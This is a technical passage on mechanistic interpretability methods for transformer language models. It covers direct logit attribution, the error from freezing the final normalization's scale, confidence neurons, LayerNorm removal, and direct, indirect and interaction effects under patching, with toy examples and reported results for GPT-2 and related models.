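The margin isn't ideal for attribution itself, because the strongest competitor can change from one run to the next. Using the unmodified run's strongest competitor for every run gives an ordinary logit difference, which splits exactly into one term per component.

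### What to compare the write with

Subtracting a rival token's logit removes whatever a component adds equally to both logits, but not a bias toward one token that is present on every prompt. If a head raises the logit for "John" more than the logit for "Mary" whatever the sentence, it gets a negative attribution whenever "Mary" is correct, even though it carries no information about the answer.

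To remove such constants, the analyst subtracts a reference write $r_c$ before projecting:

$$\text{DLA}_c^{\,r} = \frac{(w_c - r_c)\cdot d}{s}$$

Here $d$ is the output direction, such as the unembedding direction of "Mary" minus that of "John". Plain attribution sets the reference $r_c$ to zero. The main alternatives set it to the component's average output over a set of prompts or to its output on one contrasting prompt.

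Take heads A and B from the earlier worked example, with $d = (1, -1, 0)$ and a frozen scale of 3. Suppose that head A writes (2, 0, 0) when the answer is "Mary" and (0, 2, 0) when it is "John", and that each answer is correct in half the sentences. Head B writes (−1, 0, 0) every time. The attributions on a "Mary" sentence are then:

| Head | Average write | Write on a "John" sentence | Zero reference | Average reference | Contrast reference |
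|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| B | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Head B's attribution falls to zero with either alternative reference. Head A's attribution stays the same with the average reference because its average write favours neither name. It doubles with the contrast reference because, in the contrast sentence, head A favours the other name equally strongly.

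The zero reference measures how much the component's write adds to the logit difference in this run, and only these terms sum to the logit difference itself. The average reference measures how much more the component adds on this prompt than it usually does, which depends on the prompts in the average. For instance, averaging over IOI sentences removes a general tendency to output names, while averaging over ordinary web text would leave most of it in.

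The contrast reference measures only how much of the change in output between two particular prompts the component accounts for directly. The two runs have different divisors, so the analyst must choose how to scale the second write. Dividing each write by the divisor from its own run makes the terms sum exactly to the change in the logit difference. Using the first run's divisor for both, as in the formula above, estimates the direct effect of swapping in the second write while leaving the rest of the first run unchanged.

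Choosing the contrasting prompt takes as much thought as choosing the rival token. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts reveals components that distinguish the two people, but the contributions of components that detect that the answer should be a country cancel out. In the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda patched heads using two kinds of altered sentence. When they changed only the second "John", the logit difference detected one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every variant of the method detected all three. Although this was patching rather than attribution, it shows that a contrast can hide heads that matter for the task.

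Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, compared attributions between two conditions. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long strings of symbols containing either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured its preference between two answer words such as "various" and "successful". Neither word was correct, so only the change in preference between conditions mattered. For each head, they projected its output onto the difference between the two words' directions, leaving out the final divisor, and subtracted the average for one condition from the average for the other. With all the Bs placed first, the logit difference changed by 0.239 between the conditions, and zeroing a single head removed 91% of that change. Attributions narrowed the candidates from 384 heads to 192, and interventions then singled out this head.

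A researcher comparing an attribution with an ablation should use the same reference for both. Otherwise, part of the gap between them comes from the choice of baseline rather than from how the model works. Li and colleagues write out the expected change in output for both of their interventions. Zeroing a head's write should change the output by minus the head's plain attribution, and replacing the write with an average should change it by the average's attribution minus the head's own. Both expressions also include an error term for the normalization and the later layers.

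A mismatch in references is sometimes harmless. McGrath and colleagues compared plain attributions, which use the zero reference, with resample ablations, which use the layer's output on another prompt. Averaged over replacements from different prompts, the ablated layer's own attribution was close to zero, so the two references nearly agreed. However, individual replacements varied a lot, and the researchers used 15 for each prompt.

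## The final normalization and the frozen scale

Direct logit attribution treats the final normalization's divisor as a constant, but the divisor depends on what every component writes to the residual stream. Removing a component changes both the sum and the divisor, so the output can change by more or less than the attribution. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the constant divisor as a widely used trick. It causes little error for some components and outputs, but for others it misses nearly all of the component's effect.

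### What folds into the unembedding

For a stream $x$ with $n$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\rho} \odot \gamma, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2 + \varepsilon}$$

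As before, $\gamma$ is the learned gain and $\beta$ the learned shift. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

As the simplification in TransformerLens shows, the model's weights can absorb everything in LayerNorm except the division. Let $P$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean, $D_\gamma$ the diagonal matrix of gains, and $U$ the matrix whose rows are the unembedding directions. The logits are then

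$$z = \frac{(U D_\gamma P)\, x}{\sigma} + U\beta$$

The product in parentheses is the same for every input, so an analyst can compute it once and use it as a new unembedding matrix. The divisor $\sigma$ changes with $x$, so it has to stay outside. After this folding, the two kinds of normalization are equivalent, as Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Each divides a vector by a measure of its size.

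At each position, a single number divides all the logits, apart from the constants $U\beta$, so it works like a sampling temperature. A larger divisor spreads the probabilities more evenly across the tokens. Changing the divisor doesn't change the order of the tokens, unless their logits are close enough for the constants to reverse it.

Doubling the whole stream also doubles the divisor, so the logits stay the same. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove that, as a result, the final normalization removes any training incentive to lengthen the final stream. Without the normalization, training would keep lengthening the stream wherever the model already ranks the right token first, because larger logits would raise that token's probability.

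### Deriving the error

Let $r$ be the final stream, $w_c$ the write of component $c$, and $r' = r - w_c$ the stream without that write. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the divisors for $r$ and $r'$, and let $d$ be the output direction after folding. The component's exact direct effect is the output with its write minus the output without it, with the normalization recomputed:

$$\text{DE}_c = \frac{r \cdot d}{s} - \frac{r' \cdot d}{s'}$$

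Since $r = w_c + r'$, the first term splits into $w_c \cdot d / s$, which is the attribution, and $r' \cdot d / s$. This gives

$$\text{DE}_c = \text{DLA}_c + (r' \cdot d)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

If $z' = r' \cdot d / s'$ is the output that remains after the removal (ignoring the constant), the second term equals $z'\,(s'/s - 1)$. So the error is the remaining logit, or logit difference, times the relative change in the divisor, and it vanishes when the divisor doesn't change. When McGrath and colleagues use attributions to approximate direct effects, they rely on the same fact, that the logits are linear in the layers' outputs only while the scale is constant.

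In the toy model with two heads, the final stream was (2, 1, 2), the divisor was its length, 3, and the output direction was (1, −1, 0). Removing each component in turn gives:

| Component removed | New divisor | Remaining difference | Attribution | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Head A | 2.24 | −0.45 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Head B | 3.74 | 0.53 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
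| MLP layer | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.11 |

The MLP layer has an attribution of zero but a direct effect of about −0.11, because its write lengthens the stream from 2.24 to 3 and so shrinks the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.33. Head A's direct effect is larger than its attribution because, without head A, the other components give the wrong token the higher logit, and the smaller divisor widens that gap. Removing head B makes the stream longer, because head B partly cancels head A's write.

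In a more extreme case, a component writes a vector equal to one tenth of the final stream. Its attribution is one tenth of the logit, but its direct effect is zero because removing it doesn't change the stream's direction.

### How large the error is in GPT-2 small

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small. The team used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection. For each head, they computed the attribution and the exact direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then divided the average absolute gap between the two by the average size of the direct effect.

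| Version of GPT-2 small | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| After fine-tuning with LayerNorm removed | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The 0% follows from the algebra, since a constant divisor makes the error term zero. Removing LayerNorm requires further training, so the ordinary fine-tuned model serves as a control. Its error shows that further training alone doesn't reduce the error.

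Baroni and colleagues got the 49% by comparing averages, because the gap was not a consistent proportion of the direct effect from one sample to the next. A few heads or positions with very large errors could account for much of the figure, so a typical head's attribution is not necessarily off by half.

They also measured the target token's own logit, not a logit difference. The formula implies that the absolute error should usually be much smaller for a difference, although they didn't test this. Suppose a head's write is at right angles to the rest of the stream and makes up 2% of its squared length. Removing it lowers the divisor by about 1%. The attribution is then off by 0.78 if the remaining logit is −78, about the size Oskin reported for GPT-2's raw target logit, but by only 0.035 if the remaining logit difference is 3.5. Most of the 0.78 would be a shift shared by all the tokens,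 which doesn't change the softmax output.

The percentage error may fall by less than the absolute error, because many heads contribute less to a logit difference than to a raw logit, so the denominator shrinks too. Testing this would require repeating the measurement on logit differences.

There is some evidence that attributions have the right pattern even when their sizes are wrong. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) projects the outputs of three neurons in MLP layer 10 onto the vocabulary, then changes only the direct path from each neuron to the logits and measures the effect. The two methods gave essentially the same results except in magnitude.

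*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three errors in scores based on the direct path, and ranks the final rescaling as the least severe for heads in early layers. The other two come from later attention and MLP layers. The rescaling is roughly the same for all heads at a given generation step, so leaving it out changes the sizes of the scores but not their ranking. But it varies between steps, so comparing scores across positions requires dividing by each position's own scale. In GPT-2 this matters most for the first token, whose residual stream in GPT-2 Medium has nearly ten times the norm of those at other positions, according to Baroni and colleagues.

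### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons have almost no attribution for any token and still matter, because they change the divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They looked at neurons in the final MLP layer with unusually large output vectors that nevertheless add almost the same amount to every logit. Researchers call them entropy neurons or confidence neurons. (Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.)

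GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank directions in this space by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to them. The response drops to nearly zero from about the 755th direction onward. The confidence neurons write almost entirely into these last directions, much as the toy model's MLP layer writes only to the third entry. This lengthens the stream, which raises the divisor and brings all the logits closer together.

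To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average, on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in the model's loss (the negative log probability of the actual next token) twice, once with the divisor recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements didn't differ significantly. For six confidence neurons, they differed substantially. In some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the divisor was frozen, so direct logit attribution would miss most of it.

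Stolfo and colleagues call the recomputed measurement the total effect and the frozen one the direct effect. Under the definitions above, the recomputed measurement is also the exact direct effect, because no component comes after the final MLP layer, and the frozen one corresponds to the attribution.

One of these neurons, number 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer, reduces the model's confidence on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is correct but lowers it when the model is confidently wrong.

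The same mechanism appears in other model families. Stolfo and colleagues found confidence neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found them in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons had smaller output vectors than other neurons, so a search for unusually large vectors would have missed them.

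Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether these neurons affect which answer a model gives. They used prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and replaced the activations of 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 with their averages. When the model had originally given neither the remembered answer nor the one in the prompt, this ablation switched 2.5% of its answers to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. When it had originally given the remembered answer, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

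These effects are small, and a change in the divisor can't easily explain them, since it can change the order of the tokens only through the constants. The neurons' small direct writes may have decided some close cases.

### Models without LayerNorm

If a model used the same divisor for every input, attribution and direct effect would agree exactly. Heimersheim modified GPT-2 small in this way by replacing each LayerNorm's divisor with a fixed average. Replacing all the divisors at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing them one by one, with some training in between, worked after about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The modified model's loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimated was like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to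 93 million.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. Kanavalau and colleagues instead phased out all the normalizations together, and added a term to the training loss that keeps the final stream near a fixed size. The table compares the losses on OpenWebText, the web text used for the extra training:

| Model | LayerNorm kept | LayerNorm removed, Baroni and colleagues | LayerNorm removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
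|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm usually raises the loss only slightly, but Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL failed badly on a few unusual inputs. Its mean loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, against 2.44 for the original model, because of three sequences out of 10,000. These contained rare combinations, such as a line break followed by a tab, that the extra training hadn't included. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Kanavalau and colleagues' version had a mean loss of 2.65 on the Pile, so removing LayerNorm doesn't necessarily cause this failure.

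*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller increase in loss, 0.0087, from replacing all 25 normalizations with fixed scales in a modified model of GPT-2's size. The model trained for another 5,000 steps during the replacement, which may have reduced the increase.

Kanavalau and colleagues also made versions that keep only the final normalization. These don't help with direct logit attribution, because the divisor it freezes belongs to the final normalization.

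Removing LayerNorm also disabled the confidence neurons, as expected from their mechanism. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the ordinary fine-tuned version and the version without LayerNorm. Replacing their activations with averages raised the loss in the original model, but the effect disappeared in the model without LayerNorm. The effect was much weaker after ordinary fine-tuning, so the extra training probably made the neurons less important by itself. The model without LayerNorm was overconfident, and the average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the confidence neurons is only part of the reason.

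They had also expected removing LayerNorm to improve attribution patching, but on 480 IOI prompts, the method's estimates for the residual stream were no more accurate without LayerNorm. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the change in an activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation, so it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass however many components the analyst tests. Normalization had seemed a major source of error because the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero. The other nonlinear steps, in the attention and MLP layers, probably cause most of the error.

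### Models that normalize each layer's output

Some newer models add another normalization that matters for attribution. Google's Gemma 2 models normalize each attention or MLP layer's input, and also normalize its output before adding it to the stream. Kanavalau and colleagues mention a design of this kind called Peri-LN.

The final stream is still an exact sum, provided that the analyst stores each layer's output after this extra step. Splitting an attention layer into heads now requires freezing a second divisor. If head $h$ outputs $o_h$ and the layer's own divisor is $s_l$, the head's write is

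$$w_h = \frac{\gamma_l \odot o_h}{s_l}$$

where $\gamma_l$ is that normalization's gain. The divisor $s_l$ depends on all the heads in the layer. Suppose a layer has two heads whose outputs are equally long and at right angles. Removing one reduces the divisor by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the other head's write grows by 41% before any later layer has run. The same problem affects neurons in an MLP layer.

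### Whether to freeze the scale

Freezing the scale makes the attributions add up to the logit. Exact direct effects generally don't. In the toy model they sum to 0.35 instead of 0.33, and nothing guarantees that they will be even that close. Using the gradient with the divisor allowed to vary is worse. It estimates a component's effect as

$$\frac{w_c^{\perp} \cdot d}{s}$$

where $w_c^{\perp}$ is the part of the write at right angles to the final stream. These estimates add up to zero in every model, because the final stream has no part at right angles to itself.

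A frozen scale also separates the tokens a component promotes from its effect on the model's confidence. The toy MLP layer's write favours neither token, so an attribution of zero describes it better than its direct effect of −0.11, which makes the layer seem to oppose the correct token. The same write would have had a direct effect of +0.11 if the other components had favoured the wrong token by the same margin.

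Heimersheim gives another argument for freezing the scale. GPT-2 small can learn to work almost as well without LayerNorm, so treating the scale as constant probably doesn't hide much important behaviour. But because the model needed further training to do this, the result shows only that a similar model can do without a varying scale. The confidence neurons are direct evidence that the original model uses the varying scale.

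Freezing is therefore a poor choice for studying confidence or predicting how an ablation will change the loss. It can also hide part of self-repair, because removing a write changes the divisor for all the remaining writes. It doesn't reliably improve gradient estimates either. A mathematical analysis in *AtP* (2024) shows that, for patches that replace much or all of the residual stream, freezing the divisors reduces the error when the new vector has the same length as the old one or points in a very different direction. It mostly increases the error when the two vectors are close.

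An analyst can compute both the attribution and the exact direct effect from one ordinary run. The exact direct effect requires only a subtraction from the stored final stream, a new divisor and another dot product. If it differs greatly from the attribution, the component acts through the scale.

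## Direct, indirect and total effects

The exact direct effect of a component is its effect when every other write in the final stream stays the same. An ordinary ablation also changes what later components write, so its result can differ from an attribution even when the final normalization makes no difference.

The terms for these effects come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) trace the definitions to a 2001 paper by Judea Pearl and credit Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), among others, with bringing them to language models. McGrath and colleagues point out that neural networks are unusually convenient for this kind of analysis, because the researcher knows the whole causal model exactly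 and can set any variable to any value.

### Definitions

Let $w$ be a component's write on the prompt and $\tilde{w}$ its replacement, such as zero. Let $m(w)$ be the writes of all later components when they run with $w$ in the stream. Finally, let $Y(w, m)$ be the output, such as a logit difference, when the final stream contains the write $w$ and the later writes $m$, with the normalization recomputed. The three effects are then

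$$\text{TE} = Y(w, m(w)) - Y(\tilde{w}, m(\tilde{w}))$$

$$\text{DE} = Y(w, m(w)) - Y(\tilde{w}, m(w))$$

$$\text{IE} = \text{TE} - \text{DE} = Y(\tilde{w}, m(w)) - Y(\tilde{w}, m(\tilde{w}))$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect (TE). The direct effect (DE) is the effect of replacing the write only in the final sum, while later components keep their writes from the original run. The indirect effect (IE) is the rest of the total effect, which comes from the later components changing their writes. Each effect is the original output minus the modified output, so a positive effect means that the write supported the output. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.

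A component's measured effects depend on what replaces its output. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. The model gave an 88.1% probability to continuing with another number. When they replaced head 6.1's output with its output on a noisy version of the input, the probability fell to 83.9%, but when they used its output on a prompt with a different number, the probability was 88.3%. They suspect that the head helps the model recognize that a number came before the hyphen, which is true of both the original prompt and the one with a different number.

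### A later head that reads the write

In the toy model with a final normalization, head A had an attribution of 0.67 and a direct effect of 0.78. Suppose head B is in a later layer and always writes minus half of what head A writes. In the original run, head B still writes (−1, 0, 0), so the attributions don't change. But if we ablate head A, head B also writes nothing.

| Change to the final stream | Final stream | Logit difference |
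|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 2) | 0.33 |
| A's write removed, B's kept | (0, 1, 2) | −0.45 |
| Both writes removed | (1, 1, 2) | 0 |
| A's write kept, B's removed | (3, 1, 2) | 0.53 |

Ablating head A lowers the logit difference from 1/3 to 0, so its total effect is 1/3, half its attribution of 2/3. Its direct effect is still 0.78, so its indirect effect is 0.33 − 0.78 = −0.45. The indirect effect is negative because head A causes head B to push toward the wrong token.

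McGrath and colleagues define the indirect effect by a separate intervention that keeps the component's own write but sets the later components' writes to their post-ablation values, as in the table's last row. With the sign convention used here, head A's indirect effect is then 0.33 − 0.53 = −0.20 instead of −0.45. Adding the direct effect gives 0.58, which isn't the total effect.

The mismatch comes entirely from the final normalization. If we freeze the scale at 3, both definitions give an indirect effect of −1/3, and 2/3 − 1/3 equals the total effect of 1/3. The same is true in any model, however complicated its later layers are, because the logits are linear in the writes once the divisor is constant. If $\Delta_k$ is component $k$'s attribution in the original run minus its attribution in the ablated run, both with the same frozen scale, then

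$$\text{TE}_{\text{frozen}} = \Delta_c + \sum_{k \text{ after } c} \Delta_k$$

The first term is the direct effect and the sum is the indirect effect. Researchers can therefore find where an indirect effect comes from by checking which later components' attributions change after an ablation.

Some authors use the same names for other quantities. Wendler uses "indirect effect" for everything that later layers contribute to the logits in a single run. In the first toy model, which had no normalization, the MLP layer contributed 1.5 to the logit, and all of that would count as indirect effect in Wendler's sense. Under the definition above, the head's indirect effect is 1, because deleting the head reduced the MLP layer's contribution from 1.5 to 0.5.

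In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used what they call direct effect mean ablation to study a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They write that they replaced the head's output with its average, then subtracted the average and added the original output back at the end of the model. Taken literally, this keeps the head's direct contribution intact and changes only the input to later components, so it would measure an indirect effect. The description may contain a mistake, but it shows why it's worth checking a method's procedure as well as its name.

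### Path patching

To measure a direct effect by intervention, the researcher has to stop later components from responding. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes path patching as confining an intervention to a specific path and leaving the rest of the network untouched. To measure how a head affects the logits in the IOI task, Wang and colleagues:

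1. Ran the model on the original sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and stored the activations from both.
2. Ran the original sentence again with the chosen head's output from the second sentence. They froze all the other heads at their original outputs but let the MLP layers and normalizations recompute.
3. Recorded the value that reached the receiver, which in this case was the final residual stream.
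4. Ran the original sentence once more with the recorded value in place, and measured the change in the logit difference.

The receiver can also be the input to another head. Step 4 then recomputes everything after the receiver, and the result measures the first head's effect along one indirect route.

Because the MLP layers recompute, Wang and colleagues' direct effect includes any influence that passes through MLP layers but not through another head. In the first toy model, their method would give the head an effect of 3, because the MLP layer amplifies its write, whereas the direct effect as defined above is 2. Path patching can measure the latter if the researcher also freezes the MLP layers. The new final stream is then the old one minus $w$ plus $\tilde{w}$, so no layer has to run again once both writes are known.

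Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. Its output is

$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving every appearance its own label makes it possible to change them separately:

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

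Replacing only $x_1$ with another input changes what $f_0$ writes directly to the output, which gives the direct effect of $f_0$. Replacing only $x_3$ gives the indirect effect as McGrath and colleagues define it. Replacing both gives the total effect of replacing $f_0$'s write with its write on the other input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that their method is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

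They mainly used the method to test explanations. A researcher lists the paths that are thought to matter, changes the input to all the others, and checks how much the model's behaviour changes. They tried this on two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The simplest account of how the two heads get their information explained only 28.2% of their effect on the model's loss, on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the heads don't matter. Adding further paths raised this to 73.5%.

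The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so researchers can't examine every path in a large model individually. A good score also doesn't prove that an explanation is complete. If the output is set by a majority vote among several components, a bare majority of them is enough to reproduce it, even though the others vote too.

### When attribution equals the direct effect

Path patching gives exactly the same number as direct logit attribution if:

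- The output is a logit or a fixed logit difference, with no nonlinear step after the unembedding. Probabilities don't qualify.
- The replacement write has an attribution of zero. Zero ablation always satisfies this.
- The intervention changes only the path from the component straight to the final stream, so the MLP layers stay frozen as well as the heads.
- The final normalization's divisor stays the same, or the researcher freezes it.

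If the replacement has a nonzero attribution, the direct effect with a frozen scale equals the attribution computed with the replacement as the reference write.

Writes at earlier positions have no direct effect on the prediction. They can influence it only if a later head moves information to the predicting position, as happens with the second "John" in the IOI task.

### When direct and total effects agree

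A component's direct and total effects must agree when no later component reads its output. In GPT-2, this is guaranteed only for the last MLP layer, because the attention heads in the last layer come before it. Wang and colleagues use a broader definition of direct effect that includes effects passing through later MLP layers. Under that definition, the direct and total effects also agree for heads in the last layer, because no other heads come after them.

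For earlier components, the direct and total effects may be close but are rarely equal. A write usually changes the divisor used to normalize the residual stream, so it changes the input even to later components that don't respond to its direction. Agreement between the two effects also doesn't prove that later components didn't respond to the write, because their responses may cancel out.

The direct effect describes how the model put this output together, while the total effect describes what the output would have been with a different write. Neither is the component's true importance. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small models, both with output $y = x + f$. In the first, $f$ always equals $-x$, so the output is always zero. In the second, $f$ is zero when $x$ has its normal value and equals that normal value when $x$ is set to zero, so the output is the same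 either way. In both models, the direct effect of $x$ is its whole value, but setting $x$ to zero has no total effect, so the total effect alone can't distinguish them.

Testing paths separately can mislead in a similar way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider a layer that writes roughly $-x$ into a stream that already contains $x$. Changing the input to only the path through the layer, or only the path around it, changes the output, so each path appears to matter. Changing both together has almost no effect because their contributions nearly cancel.

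Direct and total effects can have opposite signs in a real model. The direct effect of head 9.6, one of GPT-2 small's name movers, supports the correct name. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence with other names, and let the rest of the model respond, the logit difference rose by 0.47 on average. Predicting the result of this ablation requires the total effect, though the direct effect is more useful for finding the heads that write the answer in the unmodified run.

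### Effects of the input through a component

Many patching studies examine how a change in the prompt affects the output through a component. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe an example from Vig's study of gender bias, in which changing "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" changes the model's continuation from "she" to "he". The study examined how much of this change passes through individual neurons or heads.

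In that analysis, the cause is the changed word and the component is the mediator. When we compare an attribution with an ablation, the cause is the component's write and the later components are the mediators.

| | Effect of the input through a component | Effect of the component itself |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The prompt | The component's write |
| Mediator | The component | The later components |
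| Direct route | Everything that bypasses the component | The component's write straight to the final stream |

A head that writes straight to the logits can therefore carry a large *indirect* effect of the input while its own effect is entirely *direct*. If we run the original prompt but insert a head's output from another prompt, the change in the model's output is the total effect of the head's write. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the same change the natural indirect effect of the input through the head. Direct logit attribution captures only the part of this change that doesn't depend on later components.

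### Noising, denoising and the interaction

Suppose we have an original prompt $a$ and an altered prompt $a'$. Let $M(a)$ be a component's output on the original prompt and $M(a')$ its output on the altered one. Write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the model's output when we run it on $a$ but insert $M(a')$. There are two ways to patch the component:

- **Noising** runs the original prompt and inserts the component's output from the altered one. Its effect is $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$.
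- **Denoising** runs the altered prompt and inserts the component's output from the original one. Its effect is $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$.

Both swap the same two outputs of the same component, but the rest of the model is processing a different prompt in each case. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, although Pearl's original paper used the name natural indirect effect for it. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is the interaction:

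$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

It measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. For example, let $M$ and the rest of the model, $B$, both equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one.

| Output | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M + B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $M \times B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The larger of $M$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

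Restoring only one part has no effect when the output needs both, as in the second row, and removing only one has no effect when either is enough. Vaidvanathan and colleagues build on work by Heimersheim and Nanda, who attributed the gap between noising and denoising to these two kinds of structure.

The interaction also appears in the total effect of changing the prompt:

$$Y(a) - Y(a') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

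PIE is the denoising effect. PDE, the pure direct effect, is $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, the change in $Y$ when everything except the component switches from the altered prompt to the original. In the second row of the table, PIE and PDE are both zero, and the interaction accounts for the whole effect.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on the curvature of the computation after the component:

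$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it. $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream. The interaction is zero if the downstream map is affine (linear plus a constant), because its second derivatives are then zero. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes on the output add, or if either change is zero. In a real transformer, attention, MLP layers and normalization make the downstream map nonlinear.

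The interaction tends to be smaller when the prompts are similar, because both changes are then small. To see whether it affects conclusions about which heads matter, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Model and task | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
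|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | One word between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small, gender bias | One gendered word | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium, IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

The low correlations overstate the disagreement somewhat, because many heads have almost no effect and tiny differences can move them a long way in the rankings. By denoising effect in GPT-2 small, for example, head 4.11 is 62nd with 0.001 and head 2.2 is 123rd with −0.008. But the two methods also disagree about heads with large effects. The values below are averages over 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences, with three unrelated names in the altered version:

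| Head | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| 9.9 | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 11.10 | −0.83 | −0.85 | 0.02 |

Head 5.5 helps the model detect that "John" occurs twice. Its output has little effect in the altered sentence, where no name repeats, because the effect depends on other heads being active at the same time. Head 9.9, a name mover, has a much smaller effect when the rest of the model is processing the original sentence rather than the altered one. Head 11.10's two effects nearly match, probably because it is in the last layer, where only one MLP layer and the final normalization can make the downstream map nonlinear.

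Researchers sometimes check their methods on transformers built by compiling a known program into the weights. For 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or input they tested. A method that works on these models could therefore still fail on a trained one.

Direct logit attribution avoids this interaction by starting at the final stream. With one frozen scale for both prompts, the map from that stream to the logits is affine, so swapping $w$ for $\tilde{w}$ in the final sum changes the logits by the same amount whichever prompt supplies the other writes. However, the method leaves out everything that later components do with the write.

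### Ablating several components

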